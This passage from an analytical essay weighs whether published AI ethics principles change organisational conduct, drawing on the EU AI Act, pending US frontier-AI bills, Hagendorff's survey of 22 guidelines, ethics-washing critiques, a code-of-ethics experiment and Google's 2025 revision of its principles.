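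Accountability in the EU is much stronger than in 2019. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies that engage in banned practices risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Commission's AI Office has also gained powers to demand information, evaluate systems and impose penalties. But the AI Act only partly meets Mittelstadt's test. It regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but does not license developers or require them to put the interests of affected people ahead of those of shareholders.

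The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals for frontier AI, all of which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would license models, whereas Mittelstadt had proposed licensing developers.

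Federal officials have already acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Because no statute backs such demands, a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

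## Whether published principles change what organisations do

Critics of AI ethics guidelines often make three complaints together: that the guidelines have no effect on how people build or use AI, that organisations publish them only to look responsible, and that publishing them delays regulation by persuading lawmakers that the industry can govern itself. Any of these can be true without the others. A company may believe in its principles and still fail to act on them, and a promise made for show can change conduct if employees or journalists hold the company to it.

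The complaints that principles have no effect, are insincere, or delay legislation each need different evidence. To show that principles have no effect, researchers have to compare organisations with and without them, or the same organisations before and after adopting them. The best evidence of insincerity would be internal documents or testimony from people who drafted the principles, since these could show what was intended. A claim about delay depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done. Records of companies citing their principles against a bill would help, especially if lawmakers then dropped it for that reason.

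### Hagendorff's evaluation of 22 guidelines

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) asked whether guidelines influence decisions in AI development and answered, "No, most often not". The article compares 22 major guidelines with each other and with the state of the AI industry.

Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen, wanted an overview of texts that covered the whole field, and did not try to collect every guideline. Hagendorff found most of them by searching six databases and took three more from AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. The selection left out texts more than five years old, texts on a single issue, most texts about one country and most company policies. The exceptions included official documents from the United States and China, and the well-known principles of Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM. The 22 texts include four reports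 by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and two versions of a long document by the IEEE, so six come from two organisations.

A subject counted only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, unless the guideline was very short. This test was stricter than the one in the 2019 review, which counted passing mentions.

| Subject | Guidelines (of 22) |
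|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination and justice | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability and well-being | 16 |
| Human oversight | 12 |
| Human autonomy | 7 |
| Diversity among AI developers | 7 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Hidden costs, such as low-paid data labelling and energy use | 2 |

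Hagendorff noticed that the guidelines most often cover subjects for which engineers have technical fixes, such as software that measures bias or methods for hiding personal details in a dataset. Industry guidelines also covered fewer subjects than those by scientists, with an average of 9.1 against 10.8. The industry average drops to 6.8 without the IEEE's two documents, which Hagendorff classed with the six other industry texts. Length explains some of the gap, since Microsoft's list of principles has only 75 words.

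Hardly any of the guidelines discussed political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda and deepfakes, and none mentioned university research's dependence on corporate money. Hagendorff also listed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) among the missing subjects, but excused the omission because the technology was speculative. Its inclusion is odd, because the OpenAI Charter, one of the 22 guidelines, is almost entirely about it. The excuse is also much weaker now that members of Congress are proposing to let a regulator block dangerous models.

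Hagendorff, like Mittelstadt, thinks that principles are poorly enforced because losing reputation or a membership is a weak threat. Developers seldom learn about ethics in their training, and companies reward them for speed. Hagendorff quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". One exception is Google, which withdrew from the US military's Project Maven after employees protested, though Hagendorff adds that fear for the company's reputation may have counted as much as ethics.

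Hagendorff sees real progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, and massive failure on diversity, human autonomy and social cohesion. But an unmet goal is poor evidence that a guideline had no effect. Hagendorff notes, for example, that about 80 per cent of professors at leading universities are men. Professors keep their posts for decades, and most of the guidelines were less than four years old at the time, so even an effective guideline could hardly have changed that figure.

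As a remedy, Hagendorff wants ethicists to learn enough about data and algorithms to give technical advice, and cites as a model a proposal for datasheets that record how a training dataset was created and what it is suitable for. Hagendorff also wants to add virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than rules. Schools, companies and professional communities would cultivate honesty, courage and care, so that developers take responsibility for their work and sometimes refuse a task. Hagendorff also calls for legal rules, independent audits, bodies that hear complaints and compensate people for harm, and more ethics teaching at universities.

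Hagendorff's appeal to virtue fits poorly with his diagnosis. If commercial pressure easily overrides principles, it will also affect developers of good character, and Mittelstadt warns that virtuous actions in companies under such pressure often come "at a high personal cost". Legal rules and audits address the lack of enforcement more directly, but Hagendorff gives them only a short paragraph.

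### Ethics-washing and the escape from regulation

Ethics-washing means using statements about ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. ACT Wiki's *Ethics washing*, an entry in a reference work for corporate treasurers, distinguishes the effect of delaying laws from the intention to delay them. The distinction is useful because a sincere industry panel could also slow a law down if lawmakers waited for its results.

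Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology had turned to ethics as the "easy" option, and calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". One example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the same speaker blamed the British government for that. A law already existed in this case, and on Wagner's account talk of ethics drew attention away from a breach of it.

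Wagner's other main example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for it to be applied to digital technology. Someone whose rights exist only in a guideline cannot go to court over them. The Commission had also threatened stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate these "potential" rights often and publicly before the Commission acted.

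Wagner proposes minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. Those who write one should involve the people concerned early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, explain how they reach decisions and justify their choice of values. They should not let ethics replace human rights, and they should state what happens when their commitments conflict with existing law.

The EU's later history is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, that ethics guidelines replace regulation. The EU adopted the AI Act after the guidelines and restated their principles in the Act's preamble, so the guidelines may have helped prepare for the law. They could still have delayed it, but nobody knows whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without them. The United States looks closer to what Wagner feared, because companies there have had principles since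 2018 and no binding federal statute covers frontier AI. But Congress has many other reasons for failing to pass laws. Mittelstadt writes that companies' declarations give policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation", which is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that policymakers acted on that reason.

Jobin and colleagues note in the introduction to their 2019 review that critics accuse the private sector of using soft law to turn social problems into technical ones, or to avoid regulation altogether. Companies and industry alliances wrote 23 of the 84 documents reviewed, and some of the team's findings about them fit the accusation. Private issuers refer to discrimination much less than to fairness or bias. They also favour technical solutions for transparency, whereas data protection offices and non-profits favour audits. Private issuers are also prominent among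 those who want to build public trust in AI through education and awareness-raising. A smaller group of sources warns that such trust may reduce scrutiny.

Companies that wanted to keep outsiders away would write about bias rather than discrimination, and about technical tools rather than audits. Discrimination is illegal in many countries, whereas engineers can treat bias as a fault in a dataset and correct it themselves. An audit gives outsiders access to records, which a technical tool need not do. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also reports meaningful differences between the three sectors, so the contrast is probably not limited to one collection of documents.

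These differences may also have innocent explanations. Software companies know more about software than about anti-discrimination law, and data protection offices recommend audits because auditing is part of their work. Jobin and colleagues give no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the differences is unclear. A company's guideline also may not reflect whether it commissions audits. The findings are therefore consistent with ethics-washing but do not prove it.

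### Studies of codes and conduct

Hagendorff and Mittelstadt both rely on an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

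Everyone then answered the same eleven short scenarios, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. The scenarios covered topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each, participants could choose between two actions or say that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, for students or for professionals.

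One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 out of 49 (43 per cent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 out of 56 (38 per cent) of those who had not. The code of ethics did not improve people's answers, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

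Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised it would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about the consequences of such decisions might work better than a code. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

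The experiment has limits that Hagendorff passes over in concluding that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero". The researchers told both groups that the company cared about ethics, so they compared a written code with a general assurance rather than with no mention of ethics. Their sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50 per cent of those without it. Even that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants were also answering a questionnaire, with no manager, deadline or penalty to consider. Murphy-Hill described the result more carefully in a news release from NC State (2018), saying that the team was "unable to find any effect".

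Earlier research on codes in other fields was divided. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people chose unethical actions less often when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt claims that codes work only where organisations embed and enforce them, citing a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010). Mittelstadt reports its finding as being that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on conduct.

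This helps explain the experiment's result. The fictional company had a code but no means of enforcing it, so the meta-analysis would predict no effect. Many AI principles also lack enforcement. But the meta-analysis appeared years before most AI guidelines, so applying it to them assumes that AI companies behave like other employers. It also doesn't establish that enforcement improves behaviour, because organisations that enforce their codes may already have been more scrupulous than the rest.

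Interviews can show what happens to published principles in developers' daily work. Griffin, Green and Welie (2023), in *The ethical agency of AI developers*, interviewed 40 developers about the ethics of their occupation. They found large gaps between how the developers saw themselves and what they experienced at work, and wide variation in the developers' ability to act on ethical concerns. This fits Hagendorff's view that organisations rarely give developers the power to raise such concerns. But forty interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, or whether the developers would have acted differently without guidelines.

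### Company commitments and their revision

AlgorithmWatch's inventory labels Deutsche Telekom's guidelines a "voluntary commitment" and the Norwegian data protection authority's report a "recommendation". Only a voluntary commitment is a promise about the issuer's own conduct, so it would be unfair to judge the Norwegian authority by whether companies followed its advice.

A commitment that promises only fairness or transparency is hard to test. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards were more specific, and included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight such commitments.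 OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. A high score may reflect things the company was doing before it signed. The study is therefore better evidence of how far outsiders can check the promises than of whether the promises changed anything. Outsiders could not check very much at most of the companies, which is a reason not to accept such commitments as a substitute for rules.

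Google's AI principles show that a company can withdraw a published commitment when its interests change. The 2018 version, published after the protests over Project Maven, listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced it with a version that has no such list, and promised instead to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A count of themes like the one in the 2019 review would hardly differ between the two versions, because the new one still mentions bias, privacy and security.

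The revision supports the complaint about enforcement, since Google could withdraw its promise without needing permission or facing a penalty. Its support for the complaint that principles have no effect is less clear. A company has little reason to delete a pledge that causes it no difficulty, so the ban on weapons had probably restricted what Google could do, or at least what it could do without embarrassment. The change also does not prove that Google was insincere in 2018. Its managers may have meant the promise and later changed their minds, and only people or records inside the company could settle that.

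### Whether the guidelines are useless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) makes the most sweeping case against AI principles. Munn calls them meaningless because people dispute their terms and struggle to apply them, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction that takes money and effort away from better work, and suggests instead thinking more broadly about systems of oppression and more narrowly about accuracy and audits.

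Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) replies that guidelines would still be useful, and in many ways necessary, even if Munn's criticisms were correct. This reply has merit. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and someone has to decide whether a system should have equal error rates for different groups before anyone can check that it does. Munn's preferred alternatives therefore rely on the kind of judgement that guidelines are meant to record, though they often do so badly. An unenforceable guideline can also become enforceable if lawmakers or employers adopt it.

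But Lundgren's defence works better for guidelines in general than for the ones organisations have published. An auditor can do almost nothing with a document that promises fairness without defining it. Lundgren's reply also doesn't refute Munn's claim about distraction, although nobody has yet supplied the evidence that claim needs. The claim depends on the assumption that the people and money now spent on principles would otherwise go to audits or campaigns for regulation, but a company that closed its ethics team might just as easily spend the savings on marketing.

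Bietti (2020), in *From ethics washing to ethics bashing*, agrees that companies use the language of ethics to defend self-regulation, but objects to critics who respond by treating ethics itself as a public relations exercise or a rival to political action. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into what people should do, and a company's principles or ethics board are at most one product of it. Critics of ethics-washing depend on that inquiry too. Someone who objects to Google dropping its pledge on weapons has to make a moral argument about weapons to show that the pledge was worth keeping, whatever Google's motives were.
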